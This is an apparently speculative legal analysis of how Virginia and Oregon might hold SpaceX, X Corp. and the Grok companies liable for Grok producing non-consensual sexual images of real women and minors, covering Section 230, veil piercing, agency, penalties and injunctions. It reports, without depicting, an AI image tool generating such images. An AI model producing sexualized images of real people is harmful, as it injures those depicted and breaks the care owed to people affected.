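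SpaceXSI also has to be careful about claiming free speech rights in Grok's output, because if a picture is the company's speech, it is harder to say that someone else provided it. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another federal appeals court used similar reasoning to deny TikTok immunity for its own recommendations. Jeff Kosseff, a legal scholar who has written a history of Section 230, told MPR News (2026) that it is still unclear whether free speech rights in Grok's output belong to the technology company, the person who wrote the prompt or the person who receives the result.

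Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon and former representative Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that they did not think it covered generative AI. Courts interpret the text and do not have to follow its drafters' later opinions. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors* (Miller, 2026) describes a suit by three Tennessee teenagers against xAI as a possible test of the law's limits.

### When @grok posts the picture itself

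The roles of host and creator are hardest to separate when an image appears on X under the name @grok, as Doe's did. Section 230 protects a service from liability for information provided by another person or company. X Corp. can argue that xAI is another company, even if both have the same parent, and that @grok should therefore be treated like any other X user.

The states answer that X Corp. helped to make the pictures. It put an "edit image" button on users' photos, and X's Safety account announced what @grok would no longer do. If X Corp.'s employees could change @grok's settings or helped to build the editing feature, the company was more than a host. If it ran the @grok account, the posts may even be its own. Those facts are in the companies' internal records, so a judge may be reluctant to rule on immunity before the states have seen them.

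Suing both X Corp. and SpaceXSI makes it harder for either to escape liability by blaming the other. If the states had sued only one of them, X Corp. could have said that xAI made the pictures, or SpaceXSI could have said that it only answered a user's request and that X Corp. showed the result to the public. With both in the same case, X Corp.'s best evidence that it was only a host is also evidence that SpaceXSI created the pictures.

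SpaceX benefits from these defences indirectly. If the states seek to hold it liable for X Corp.'s conduct and X Corp. is immune, SpaceX has no liability to share.

X Corp. and SpaceXSI could also both blame the users instead of each other. If a judge decided that the person who typed the request was the only creator of the content, Section 230 could protect X Corp. as the host and SpaceXSI as the provider of the tool. The states would then have to rely on what each company had promised about its safeguards.

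## When a parent company is liable for what its subsidiaries did

If SpaceX stays in the cases, the states will have to prove that SpaceX itself broke the law or persuade the court to hold it liable for what SpaceXSI or X Corp. did. Either would be difficult against any parent company, and harder here because the worst of the images came before SpaceX owned Grok or X.

Gary Simon, a corporate lawyer, told Reuters that when a company becomes a subsidiary of its buyer, "no prior liabilities of the target necessarily become liabilities of the parent", according to Hughes Hubbard's *Gary Simon Discusses with Reuters Triangular Merger of SpaceX and xAI*. The rule has exceptions, and the states will need one of them.

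### Bestfoods: a parent answers for its own acts

The best-known statement of the rule is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *U.S. v. Bestfoods* (1998). The federal government wanted CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, to pay for cleaning up industrial waste from a chemical plant that CPC's now-defunct subsidiary, Ott Chemical, had run. Federal pollution law allows suits against anyone who "owned or operated" a facility when the waste was dumped, and the government argued that CPC had operated the plant by taking an active part in running Ott.

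The Court unanimously rejected that reasoning. A parent is directly liable under this law if it operates the subsidiary's facility, "not simply because it operates the subsidiary", as Mondaq's *Environmental Law Bulletin* puts it. Owning Ott's shares and choosing its directors did not make CPC an operator of the plant.

The decision still left the government two ways to hold a parent company liable, according to *U.S. v. Bestfoods Postscript* (Cannon and Michaels, 2003). Liability is derivative if a court can pierce the corporate veil, and direct if the parent's own activities make it an operator. CPC could still be directly liable because one of its managers, who had no job at Ott, had played a conspicuous part in dealing with the plant's pollution. The Court sent the case back so that the lower courts could examine what he had done.

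*Bestfoods* interpreted a federal pollution law, so it does not bind judges interpreting Virginia's and Oregon's consumer laws. But the Court relied on old principles of corporate law that both states share. Under those principles, SpaceX would have to have taken part in the alleged deception, just as the parent company in *Bestfoods* would have to have taken part in running the chemical plant. The states need evidence that SpaceX itself helped design, sell or describe Grok, not just that it had power over the companies that did.

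In a separate lawsuit, Mississippi residents sued xAI and SpaceX in June over noise from a data center's power plant, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2026). Under the reasoning in *Bestfoods*, SpaceX's direct liability there would depend on whether it helped run the power plant.

### Which job was Musk doing?

Parent companies usually put some of their own people in charge of their subsidiaries. If everything those people did counted as the parent's act, limited liability would give the parent very little protection. The Supreme Court therefore presumed in *Bestfoods* that someone with posts at both companies is acting for the subsidiary when making the subsidiary's decisions.

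This presumption could help SpaceX a great deal. Musk is its chief executive, and the City of Baltimore alleges that he has also been chief executive of X.AI Corp. throughout the relevant period. Suppose he told Grok's engineers in April to loosen a filter on sexual images. SpaceX would say he gave the order as head of the AI company, and a court following *Bestfoods* would start by assuming this was true.

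To overcome the presumption, the states would have to show that Musk went so far beyond a parent company's normal role that he was acting for SpaceX. That role includes reviewing a subsidiary's results, supervising its budget and setting general policies. An order to keep Grok's filters weak so that SpaceX could report faster growth before its June share sale would go beyond that role, but no such order is public.

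Musk's pay gives the states weak evidence that he was working for SpaceX. SpaceX says in its prospectus that xAI granted him a performance award in November 2025, which SpaceX took over when it bought xAI. In March 2026 SpaceX replaced the award with about 302 million of its own restricted shares, which he can earn only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and completes enormous data centers away from Earth. SpaceX was therefore rewarding Musk for building up the AI business. But many corporate groups pay a subsidiary's managers in the parent's shares, and neither condition concerns Grok's image tools.

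The presumption does not cover people who worked only for SpaceX. If a SpaceX manager with no post in the AI business approved Grok's image settings, SpaceX could not say the manager was acting for SpaceXSI. CPC had the same problem with its manager at the chemical plant.

The states should therefore ask for the employment records of the management team that SpaceX told investors it had installed at xAI. Under the merger agreement that SpaceX published, the officers of K2 Merger Sub 2 LLC, the empty company SpaceX had created for the deal, became the officers of X.AI Holdings LLC. SpaceX could thus choose who ran the holding company, but anyone who took a post there could also act on that subsidiary's behalf. The agreement does not name the managers of the two Grok companies.

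### Direct participation

Courts have applied the same idea outside pollution law. In *Forsythe v. Clark USA* (2007), the families of two men killed in a refinery fire argued that the refinery's parent had forced through budget cuts that made the work unsafe. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a parent can be liable if it could have foreseen the injury and went beyond setting a tight budget by imposing a budget strategy through its own specific directions, without regard for the subsidiary's interests.

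On that reasoning, SpaceX could tell SpaceXSI to increase Grok's subscription revenue without becoming responsible for how it did so. If SpaceX told it to raise revenue by keeping sexual images of real people available, or by cutting the staff who tested for them, SpaceX would be participating directly. *Forsythe* was a negligence case and does not bind either court, but its distinction between setting a financial goal and directing how to meet it is sensible.

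In a consumer case, the states must also connect SpaceX's participation to what customers were told or should have been told. The most useful evidence would show that a SpaceX employee wrote or approved a claim about Grok's safeguards, or decided not to tell customers that the safeguards had failed. Virginia would still have to prove that SpaceX was a "supplier" of Grok or X. If a SpaceX engineer adjusted a filter, SpaceX might be partly responsible for the resulting images without being the seller.

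SpaceX would usually not be liable for doing nothing after February, because an owner has no general duty to prevent its subsidiary's misconduct. But a company that takes on a safety task can be liable for doing it badly. SpaceX told investors that it was introducing controls at xAI, so the states could ask whether these covered Grok's images. If they were only the financial controls every listed company needs, they would not help the states' case much.

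SpaceX's best reply is that SpaceXSI made the decisions. The plaintiffs seem to concede part of this by blaming a subsidiary's executives for allowing the images.

### Agency

A company can act through an agent. If SpaceX and SpaceXSI agreed that SpaceXSI would market Grok on SpaceX's behalf and under its control, SpaceX would be liable for what SpaceXSI said in that marketing. The agreement need not be in writing, and the companies need not have called it agency.

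A subsidiary is its parent's agent only if the parent's control covers the task in question. SpaceXSI might be SpaceX's agent for one advertising campaign without being its agent for designing the image generator. Ownership alone does not make a subsidiary an agent. A parent can replace a subsidiary's directors and hopes to profit from its work, so if that were enough, nearly every subsidiary would be an agent.

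The right evidence would be a services contract, a rule that SpaceX must approve Grok's public statements, or subscription money that went directly to SpaceX because the product was SpaceX's own. In a May post reported by Xinhua, Musk called the renamed business "the AI products from SpaceX". That supports the view that SpaceXSI was selling on SpaceX's behalf, but it is little evidence of who controlled the selling. SpaceXSI can answer that it developed Grok before it had any connection to SpaceX and kept selling the same product afterwards.

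A state could also argue apparent agency, which applies when a company leads customers to believe that someone else is acting for it, even if the two have no such agreement. The SpaceXAI brand would be the states' main evidence, at least for customers who signed up after July. But the belief must come from something SpaceX did, and usually the customer must have relied on that belief. The theory therefore fits subscribers better than women whose photos Grok alters, since those women haven't relied on any such belief.

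A shared name may not be enough either. In *Eads v. Borman* (2012), the Oregon Supreme Court refused to hold a company liable for a doctor's alleged malpractice, although the doctor's practice was in a building that carried the company's name. An Oregon court would look for evidence that SpaceX presented itself as Grok's provider.

### Common enterprise

Federal courts developed this theory in cases brought by the Federal Trade Commission, which often pursues scams run through several companies. If the companies share owners, managers, offices, money and advertising, and do not really operate as separate businesses, a court can treat them as one enterprise and hold each liable for the deception. This prevents a swindler from avoiding liability by making false promises through one company and taking payments through another.

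This theory fits the Grok companies and X Corp. fairly well. They have shared a corporate parent since March 2025, X subscriptions included access to Grok, and Baltimore alleges that the companies acted "jointly and in concert" to launch, promote and make money from Grok. If a court accepted the theory, the states would not need to work out which company earned the revenue from each subscription or wrote each policy.

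SpaceX is a poorer fit because it launches rockets and sells satellite internet, and has its own customers and staff. The states would rely on the period after February, when SpaceX was integrating xAI's operations, refinancing its debts and renaming it. SpaceX could reply that buyers normally do these things after an acquisition. The states would have a better case if they had evidence that money and employees moved between the companies without contracts or proper accounts.

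One old case, *P.F. Collier & Son v. FTC* (1970), goes further in the states' favour. It concerned deceptive encyclopedia sales, and a federal appeals court held that a parent could be responsible without actively running its subsidiary if it had the power to direct the subsidiary's policy, knew of the deceptive practices, tacitly approved them and failed to use its influence to stop them.

SpaceX has had that power since February. It also knew about Virginia's accusations by the autumn, because it disclosed Jones's 19 October warning to investors. But knowing about an accusation is not the same as approving deception, and SpaceX can point to the tighter protections that SpaceXSI says it introduced.

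*Collier* is also 28 years older than *Bestfoods* and is hard to reconcile with it. *Collier* concerned an FTC order to stop a practice, so a judge might find it more persuasive for a ban on future conduct than for penalties. The courts in Richmond and Portland do not have to adopt either *Collier* or the wider common enterprise theory, and SpaceX, X Corp. and SpaceXSI would all object.

### Veil piercing in Virginia, Oregon and Nevada

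Veil piercing could make SpaceX liable for a subsidiary's deception even if SpaceX took no part in it. The states would first have to prove that the subsidiary was liable, then show that SpaceX had abused the separation between the companies. The abuse can come after the deception, so SpaceX's lack of involvement in January would not be a complete defence.

The Virginia Supreme Court called piercing the corporate veil an extraordinary step in *Cheatle v. Rudd's Swimming Pool Supply* (1987). It allows piercing when a company and its owner are no longer distinct and treating them as separate would cause an injustice. The owner must have used or controlled the company to evade a personal obligation, to commit fraud, a crime or an injustice, or to gain an unfair advantage. In *Dana v. 313 Freemason* (2003), a condominium association's case against the people behind a developer, the court added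 that no single rule or factor determines whether to pierce.

Oregon has a more precise test, set out in *Amfac Foods v. International Systems & Controls* (1982). A creditor must show that the owner actually exercised control over the company, behaved improperly in doing so, and thereby left the creditor unable to collect. Improper conduct can include giving the company too little money to cover its foreseeable liabilities, draining its assets or mixing its money with the owner's.

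Suppose Oregon won $100 million against SpaceXSI. If SpaceXSI could pay, Oregon would have no reason to pierce the corporate veil. If SpaceXSI could not pay because Grok had lost customers, a court would probably still not hold SpaceX liable, since a business failure is not an abuse of the corporate form. But if SpaceX had moved Grok's subscription income into its own accounts and left SpaceXSI with the lawsuits, Oregon would have a good case for piercing the veil.

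The public evidence suggests that SpaceX was putting money into its AI subsidiaries rather than taking money out, because it borrowed $20 billion to repay the group's old debts. The states could still ask whether SpaceXSI ever had enough money of its own to cover the lawsuits its products were likely to cause. The shared brand and management are evidence that the companies were close, but closeness is only part of what each of these tests requires.

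X.AI Holdings LLC also stands between SpaceX and the operating companies, and X.AI LLC is itself a subsidiary of X.AI Corp. To pierce the corporate veil, a court would have to disregard each company in the chain or find that SpaceX had dominated the whole group.

The judges may apply the law of the state where each subsidiary was formed instead of their own states' tests. Many courts use that law to decide whether an owner is liable for a company's debts, and a Virginia statute applies it to the liability of members of LLCs formed elsewhere. If the SpaceXSI companies are the renamed X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC, Nevada law would apply to all three subsidiaries. The law of SpaceX's home state, Texas, matters less because the subsidiaries' limited liability is at stake.

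Nevada's statute allows veil piercing only if the owner influences and governs the company, the two are inseparable, and treating them as separate would "sanction fraud or promote a manifest injustice". The statute has a judge decide this, which SpaceX would probably prefer to a jury. The states can argue that they are enforcing their own consumer laws and that Nevada law should not determine who is liable for deceiving Virginians. That argument is stronger for direct participation and agency, which concern SpaceX's conduct, than for veil piercing, which concerns the protection Nevada gave the subsidiaries' owners.

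Which state's law applies probably matters less than the evidence. A plaintiff can't pierce the corporate veil in any of the three states by showing only common management and full ownership, so SpaceX would win under any of their tests if there were no other evidence.

### Successor liability

A company that buys another company's assets ordinarily does not take on the seller's debts. The Virginia Supreme Court listed four exceptions in *Harris v. T.I., Inc.* (1992), and Oregon has recognized much the same list since *Erickson v. Grande Ronde Lumber* (1939). The buyer is liable if it agreed to take on the debts, if the deal was in substance a merger, if the buyer merely continues the seller's business under another name, or if the deal was a fraud on creditors.

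SpaceX bought a holding company and left the businesses in the operating companies, so successor liability hardly applies. The states could point out that most of xAI's investors became SpaceX investors, which is a common sign that a purchase was really a merger. Under the agreement SpaceX published, holders received 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share, although employees and other service providers could choose cash for some of theirs. But a court normally treats a purchase as a merger when the old company hands over its business and becomes an empty shell, which X.AI Corp., X.AI LLC and X Corp. did not do.

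SpaceX also did not expressly agree to take on their lawsuits, and a court should not read its promises about shares and options as a promise to pay damages over Grok's images.

SpaceX could still become liable as a successor, even for what the Grok companies did in January, if it closed those companies and continued their business itself, as Musk's May announcement implied.

### The same image on three dates

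Suppose a stranger tags @grok under a Portland woman's holiday photo and Grok posts an illegal sexual version of it on 5 January, 1 April or 10 November 2026. The states are suing over deception, so the image would be evidence that a promise about safeguards was false on the date Grok posted it.

| Company | 5 January 2026 | 1 April 2026 | 10 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two Grok companies, now SpaceXSI | Direct liability for their own promises and omissions | The same | The same, under a new name |
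| X Corp. | Direct liability for its own promises; perhaps common enterprise with the Grok companies | The same, with the 14 January announcement as a further promise | The same |
| SpaceX | Only successor liability or veil piercing, and only on later facts | Direct participation, agency or common enterprise, with evidence of SpaceX's role; veil piercing if it abused the subsidiaries | The same theories, with the SpaceX brand and Virginia's warning as extra evidence |

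SpaceX was not Grok's parent on 5 January, so it could not have directed Grok as its parent that day. There is also no evidence that SpaceXSI's predecessors were acting as SpaceX's agents. To hold SpaceX liable for this image, the states would need to rely on something that happened after February, such as SpaceX stripping the Grok companies of their assets or absorbing their business.

By 1 April, SpaceX had owned the companies for 58 days. The image would now contradict X's announcement that @grok no longer made such edits, which strengthens the case against X Corp. The purchase makes it possible for SpaceX to be liable too, but the states would still need evidence that it participated. They could argue that it did if it had reviewed Grok's safeguards in March and decided to leave them alone, but probably not if it had only changed the accounting system.

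The states have their best chance against SpaceX with the 10 November image, because by then the AI business had carried SpaceX's name for four months and SpaceX knew that Virginia was threatening to sue. A customer could more plausibly believe that SpaceX was behind Grok, and a judge who followed *Collier* could ask why SpaceX had not stopped the images. The June share listing requires SpaceX to publish more, and those reports may help show what it knew. The listing does not otherwise help the states, because selling shares to the public does not change who runs Grok.

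The two SpaceXSI companies might not be equally liable on any of these dates. If the LLC sold the subscription and made the promise, the corporation could deny direct liability for the deception. The state might then argue agency or common enterprise to connect the corporation to the LLC's conduct, so these theories may matter to the states even if SpaceX leaves the case.

### Does continuing conduct solve the timing problem?

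The states say the problem never ended, because Grok can still make non-consensual sexual images. If tests from the spring or autumn support this, SpaceX cannot defeat the case just by pointing to the date of its purchase.

However, evidence that the conduct continued would not make SpaceX liable for what happened before the acquisition. Plaintiffs usually make the argument that a violation continued to avoid a deadline for suing, and the states sued within a year of the surge. If Hill Deliveries went on using vans with bad brakes after Hill Foods bought it, Hill Foods might become responsible for later accidents by taking charge of the vans, but not for the earlier accident.

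The states would do better to treat each later statement as a new deception. A policy that stays on a website can mislead someone who signs up in March just as it misled someone in December. This approach helps most against X Corp. and SpaceXSI, because the company that published the policy is still responsible for it. SpaceX becomes responsible if it adopted the policy, approved it or repeated it to customers.

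Musk's statements may be more useful. The Record reports that he has assured the public and regulators that Grok can no longer generate such images. Any assurance he gave after 2 February came from the chief executive of SpaceX, which by then owned Grok. SpaceX would cite the presumption in *Bestfoods* to argue that he was speaking for the AI company.

That reply may be weaker here than it was for CPC. A court can examine how two companies operated to determine which one ran a chemical plant, but deception claims depend on what the audience would reasonably have understood. An ordinary reader of Musk's posts does not know which company he is speaking for. The state would still need to show why that reader would have thought he was speaking for SpaceX rather than for xAI, X or himself. That would be difficult for February and easier from May, when he began calling Grok one of SpaceX's products.

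### Why Musk's control does not make SpaceX liable for January

The states can argue that the purchase changed little in practice, because Musk controlled the AI business, X Corp. and SpaceX before and after 2 February. It may seem unfair for moving Grok between his companies to affect liability.

But Musk's control of each company does not make the companies responsible for one another. Suppose Ms Hill controls both Hill Deliveries and a bookshop. She tells the delivery drivers to skip their brake checks, and a cyclist is injured as a result. The cyclist may have a claim against Hill Deliveries and perhaps against Ms Hill. The bookshop played no part in the accident and did not own Hill Deliveries at the time. It may also have lenders and other shareholders, who would lose money if the cyclist could collect from it. This would still be true if Ms Hill had the bookshop buy Hill Deliveries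 a month later.

Musk had no reason to make any decision about Grok on SpaceX's behalf on 5 January unless SpaceX had some role in the matter.

In *SSP Partners v. Gladstrong Investments* (2008), the Texas Supreme Court similarly refused to treat affiliated companies as a single business merely because they shared things like names, offices, employees and accounting. The ruling does not bind judges in Virginia or Oregon, but it explains the objection well. Companies may cooperate closely without abusing their separate existence, and creditors need evidence of abuse to collect from an affiliate.

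Musk's control before February is more useful for proving what SpaceX knew. Courts often treat a chief executive's knowledge as the company's knowledge when it concerns the company's business. Musk knew about the complaints in January, so SpaceX would struggle to claim in April that it had bought Grok without knowing about the problem. That knowledge could make SpaceX's later conduct look worse, but it would not mean that SpaceX itself produced the January images.

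Virginia has one indirect way to use Musk's control of the companies against SpaceX. In *C.F. Trust v. First Flight* (2003), the Virginia Supreme Court accepted reverse veil piercing, which means a judge can sometimes make a company pay its owner's personal debts. In theory, the state could ask a court to hold Musk liable for the Grok companies' January conduct and then make SpaceX pay what he owed. The state would need to prove abuse at both steps, and Musk is not a defendant.

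The court also told judges to consider innocent investors and creditors before taking this step. SpaceX sold more than 555 million shares to the public in June, so much of the cost would fall on people who had no say over Grok. The state could answer that the prospectus warned investors about litigation over Grok. But that warning was about lawsuits SpaceX's subsidiaries might lose, not about the risk that SpaceX might have to pay Musk's personal debts.

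## What the states can collect and order, and from whom

Virginia and Oregon want civil penalties, repayment of their legal costs, the return of illegal profits and injunctions banning the alleged practices, according to The Record. A civil penalty is a fine that requires no criminal conviction, and an injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. A court can impose these remedies only on a company that it holds liable. SpaceX probably has far more money than the other three defendants, but the states can collect from it only if they win against SpaceX itself.

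### The amounts in the two laws

Blair and Lewis (2026) report in *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* that Virginia is asking for up to $2,500 per violation, the ordinary maximum under the *Virginia Consumer Protection Act* in the Code of Virginia. Oregon's maximum is $25,000 per violation under *ORS 646.642 Civil penalties* in the Oregon Revised Statutes. *Chapter 646* of those statutes also sets Oregon's rules on refunds and legal fees.

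| Remedy | Virginia | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a wilful violation | Up to $2,500 each | Up to $25,000 each |
| Penalty for wilfully breaking an injunction | Up to $5,000 each | Up to $25,000 each |
| Refunds | Money acquired unlawfully from an identifiable person | Money that someone lost through an unlawful practice |
| Legal costs | Attorney's fees, costs, and investigation expenses of up to $1,000 per violation | Reasonable attorney fees, for whichever side wins |

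The penalties go to the state, so a woman whose photo Grok altered would get nothing from them.

Both states must prove that a violation was wilful before they can collect a penalty for it. Oregon's standard is fairly low, because a company acts wilfully if it should have known that it was breaking the law. In Virginia, if the attorney general sends a company a certified letter identifying the violation and the company continues it, that is enough to prove wilfulness unless the company can rebut it.

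Jones's notice of 19 October may have been such a letter. If so, it would help him with the five weeks before he sued, but not with the images from December and January. It would help against SpaceX only if SpaceX itself was engaging in the practice.

Oregon takes a financial risk by suing SpaceX, because the judge may order the losing side to pay the winner's attorney fees. The section of Virginia's Act that lets the attorney general recover fees does not provide the same for defendants.

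### What counts as one violation

Neither state's penalty section defines what counts as one violation. A judge could count each misleading statement, each customer it reached, each day it stayed online or each image that proved it false, and the choice could change the total penalty by a factor of thousands.

Images are probably a poor choice, though an intuitive one, because they are only evidence of the alleged deception. The estimate of 3 million sexualized images is also not broken down by state.

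The following illustrative sums compare a count of statements with a count of X account holders and assume that the judge sets the maximum penalty every time.

| Counting rule | Virginia | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| One violation for each of ten misleading statements | 10 × $2,500 = $25,000 | 10 × $25,000 = $250,000 |
| One violation for each X account holder in the state | 2 million × $2,500 = $5 billion | 200,000 × $25,000 = $5 billion |

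The figure of ten statements is invented. The Oregon Department of Justice quotes a reference to "millions of Virginians" on X. Focal News' *Oregon AG Dan Rayfield Sues SpaceX Over Grok AI's Explicit Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Oregon's complaint puts the number of Oregonians with accounts in the hundreds of thousands. Focal News is a weak source (it dates Grok's launch to 2022, a year too early), but the figure is plausible. For accounts, the table uses the lowest round numbers that fit these descriptions.

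Both $25,000 and $5 billion are poor forecasts. The first would be trivial for these companies, and the second would require counting every account holder as a separate victim, including people who never read about Grok's safeguards. Counting each day as a violation gives a total in between. A misleading policy that stayed online for 300 days would cost $750,000 in Virginia and $7.5 million in Oregon.

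A recent verdict against Meta suggests the states could get much more than that. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children, and ordered it to pay $375 million at the maximum of $5,000 per violation, according to LexBlog. That works out to 75,000 violations in a state of about two million people. The same number of violations would cost $187.5 million at Virginia's maximum and almost $1.9 billion at Oregon's.

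The states will also need evidence for whatever they count. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. It struck out another $42 million for sales conversations because the state had not shown what the sales staff said. Virginia and Oregon should therefore ask X Corp. how many people in each state saw its 14 January announcement about @grok, since that number would be much easier to defend than a count of every account.

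The counting rule also affects how much Virginia can recover in investigation expenses. The cap is $1,000 per violation, so a judge who found ten violations could award at most $10,000, whatever the investigation cost.

### Separate penalties or one shared bill

Both laws impose the penalty on a "person" who wilfully broke the law, and each company counts as a person. This most naturally means that each defendant pays for its own violations. If the Richmond court found 100,000 violations by X Corp. and 40,000 by SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, and set the maximum penalty, X Corp. would owe $250 million and the LLC $100 million. SpaceX would owe nothing unless the court also held it liable.

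The alternative is joint and several liability, under which each company owes the full amount but the state can collect it only once. A judge might choose this if the companies had acted as a common enterprise. If one company then ran out of money, the states could collect the rest from the other.

It is less clear whether a state can collect two full penalties when two companies take part in the same deception. In Oregon's antitrust law, the Oregon Revised Statutes' *646.760 Civil penalties; attorney fees; mitigation* (2011) expressly allows separate penalties on a company and on the individuals who acted for it. The section on consumer penalties has no such wording, so the companies could argue that Oregon may collect only one penalty for each deception. Oregon could reply that each company that misleads a customer breaks the law separately.

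The amount the states can collect also depends on why SpaceX is liable. If a court pierced the corporate veil, SpaceX would owe the subsidiary's penalty, and the total would stay the same. If SpaceX had itself wilfully misled customers, the court could impose an additional penalty on it.

Under Virginia's Act, a supplier is not liable if it proves that the violation was an act of the manufacturer or distributor over which it had no control. X Corp. could use this defence to blame xAI for Grok's weak filters. But it would have to prove that it had no control over them, which would be difficult if its staff could change @grok's settings. The defence would not cover X Corp.'s own announcements.

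SpaceXSI is more likely to raise the Act's other defence, which covers a genuine error made despite reasonable procedures to prevent it. That fits its public position that users defeated its safeguards. But permissive instructions that xAI wrote on purpose would be hard to describe as an error.

### Refunds, profits and the company that got the money

Restitution gives customers back what they paid, while disgorgement makes a company give up what it gained, whether or not the money goes to its customers. *Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X* (Nanguneri, 2026) reports that Oregon is asking for "any profits" from the tool, and The Record reports that both states want illegal profits returned. The news reports do not mention refunds, though both states' laws allow them.

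Refunds would suit a subscriber who chose Grok because she believed its safety claims. They would make little sense for a man who paid in January to keep undressing women in photos, because he got what he paid for. The states need disgorgement to make the companies give up the money they earned from customers like him.

Neither law mentions disgorgement. Virginia's court can order refunds, restoring money to "any identifiable person" from whom a company acquired it unlawfully, and has to identify those people within 180 days of a permanent injunction. Oregon's court can also make orders "necessary to ensure cessation of unlawful trade practices", so Oregon can argue that a company will not stop a profitable practice while it keeps the profits. This is a better argument for disgorgement than Virginia has, but it is still strained.

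The companies would probably cite *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), in which the US Supreme Court held that a federal law allowing injunctions did not allow courts to order the return of money. The decision does not bind state judges interpreting state laws, but it would support the argument that a legislature would have mentioned disgorgement if it had wanted to allow it.

If a court allows disgorgement, the states will have to trace the money. Someone who bought X's $8 Premium subscription on 10 January may have paid X Corp., which may have passed part of the $8 to xAI for the use of Grok. An app store may have taken a commission first. Someone who bought the $30 SuperGrok subscription in Grok's own app probably paid one of the two Grok companies, but which one is not public. The states need the payment records and the contracts between the companies to work out how much each company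 gained.

SpaceX would have something to give up only if the subsidiaries later passed this money to it, or if it shared in subscription income after buying them in February. Its consolidated accounts cannot show whether either happened.

In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the Supreme Court limited disgorgement in federal securities cases to a wrongdoer's net profits. It also warned against making one person give up profits that went to another, unless the two were partners in the wrongdoing. If the courts in Richmond and Portland followed this approach, it would be hard to justify ordering SpaceX to give up money that X Corp. had kept.

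There may also be little profit to collect. SpaceX's AI segment had $2.56 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 but an operating loss of $1.26 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Cloud computing contracts, which are unrelated to the undressing images, supplied $1.6 billion of the revenue. The companies can argue that a loss-making business has no profits to return.

The states would want a narrower calculation that takes the income from image subscriptions and subtracts only the cost of generating those images. The choice of costs can change the result a great deal. The same segment made $1.15 billion by adjusted EBITDA, a measure of earnings that leaves out several large expenses, including the declining value of equipment.

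A win for the states could also lead to claims from customers. Those who lost money can sue for their actual losses or a minimum sum ($500 in Virginia, $200 in Oregon), and both states pause the deadline for these suits while the attorney general's case is pending. In Oregon, a final judgment for the state also serves as initial proof of the violation in a customer's own case, but only against the company the judgment names. A judgment against X Corp. would therefore not help a customer suing SpaceX.

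### Which company could carry out an order

The Oregon Department of Justice announced the lawsuits as an attempt to win "significant new protections". No single defendant could provide all of them:

| What a court might order | Who could do it |
|---|---|
| Make Grok refuse to undress real people, and check finished images | SpaceXSI |
| Change what @grok may post | X Corp., SpaceXSI or both, depending on who runs the account |
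| Remove the "edit image" button from X | X Corp., perhaps with SpaceXSI's help |
| Take down images and disable the separate addresses where they remain | X Corp. |
| Correct a misleading safety claim | The company that made the claim |
| Pay for safety staff, set group-wide rules and replace managers | SpaceX, though each subsidiary can also spend its own money |

An order against X Corp. alone would not affect Grok's own app and website, just as X's restrictions in January did not. An order against SpaceXSI alone could stop new images but would not remove existing ones from X.

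The states would hardly need an order against SpaceX if its subsidiaries obeyed theirs. But SpaceX could make it hard for them to obey by cutting the budget for Grok's safety team, and a court could order it not to. To get that order, the states would have to show that SpaceX had broken their consumer laws or, in Oregon, that it was about to.

A more basic problem is that the cases are about deception. If an injunction banned only false statements, X Corp. could comply by deleting its promises about safeguards, and SpaceXSI could leave the image generator as it was.

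Oregon has a better chance than Virginia of getting filters. It can rely on its claims about undisclosed defects and unconscionable tactics, and on the court's power to issue orders that ensure the practices stop. But a company can easily answer the defect claim by disclosing the defect without fixing it. Virginia can ask its court to "restrain and prevent" violations, but to get filters it would have to argue that Grok will go on misleading people unless SpaceXSI changes the product.

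The order might also protect only people in the state that won it. SpaceXSI has shown in Minnesota that it can change Grok for users in one state. But a block based on the user's location would not fully protect a woman in Portland, because a user in Texas could still alter her photo. Oregon would need an order that also covered images of Oregonians altered by users elsewhere, and the companies would object that Oregon was regulating users in Texas.

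### How far an injunction reaches after a reorganization

Companies cannot avoid an injunction by acting through people it does not name. Under Oregon's court rules, an injunction binds the defendants, their officers, agents, employees and attorneys, and anyone else who knows about the order and actively works with them to break it. The federal courts have almost the same rule, which the US Supreme Court traced to older common law in *Regal Knitwear v. NLRB* (1945). Virginia's Act does not specify whom an injunction binds, but a Virginia judge would probably apply similar principles.

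If the Portland court ordered only SpaceXSI to stop Grok from undressing people, the head of SpaceXSI would still have to obey the order, even though it named only the company. Owning SpaceXSI would not by itself require SpaceX to obey. But if SpaceX knew about the order and told SpaceXSI's engineers to switch the feature back on, the court could punish SpaceX for contempt, which means disobeying a court order.

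This gives the states some power over SpaceX even if the court dismisses it from the case. SpaceX could not help anyone violate the order, but the order would not require it to pay for safety staff or supervise its subsidiaries. The states would need an injunction against SpaceX itself to require either.

The group reorganized often enough in 2026 that the states have reason to plan for another change. An injunction would still apply if a defendant changed its name, and a company that absorbed SpaceXSI in a merger would normally have to obey the injunction in its place.

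An injunction might not bind another company that took over Grok. If SpaceX moved the model, staff and customers into a new subsidiary that carried on as before, a court would probably hold the subsidiary to the injunction, especially if the move looked like an attempt to avoid it. In *Regal Knitwear*, the Supreme Court said that such cases depend on the actual relationship between the old company and the new one. An independent buyer that knew nothing about the injunction would have a much better argument that it was not bound.

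The states could avoid most of this uncertainty by asking for an order that requires notice before any transfer of Grok or X and makes the new owner accept the same restrictions. That would be more useful to them than a long list of affiliates, because SpaceX can create a new affiliate in a day.

If the company broke the order, it could face contempt as well as the penalties for violating an injunction. Virginia's maximum penalty would double to $5,000 per violation. Oregon's would remain $25,000, but a precise order would make it easier to decide what counts as a violation.

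### Who could afford to pay

The whole group could pay almost any plausible judgment. According to the broker XTB, it had about $100 billion in cash and investments at the end of June, and roughly $39.3 billion of debt and finance leases. Fortune (2026) reports that it also raised $25 billion by selling bonds. The illustrative $10 billion for both states would be about a tenth of its cash and investments.

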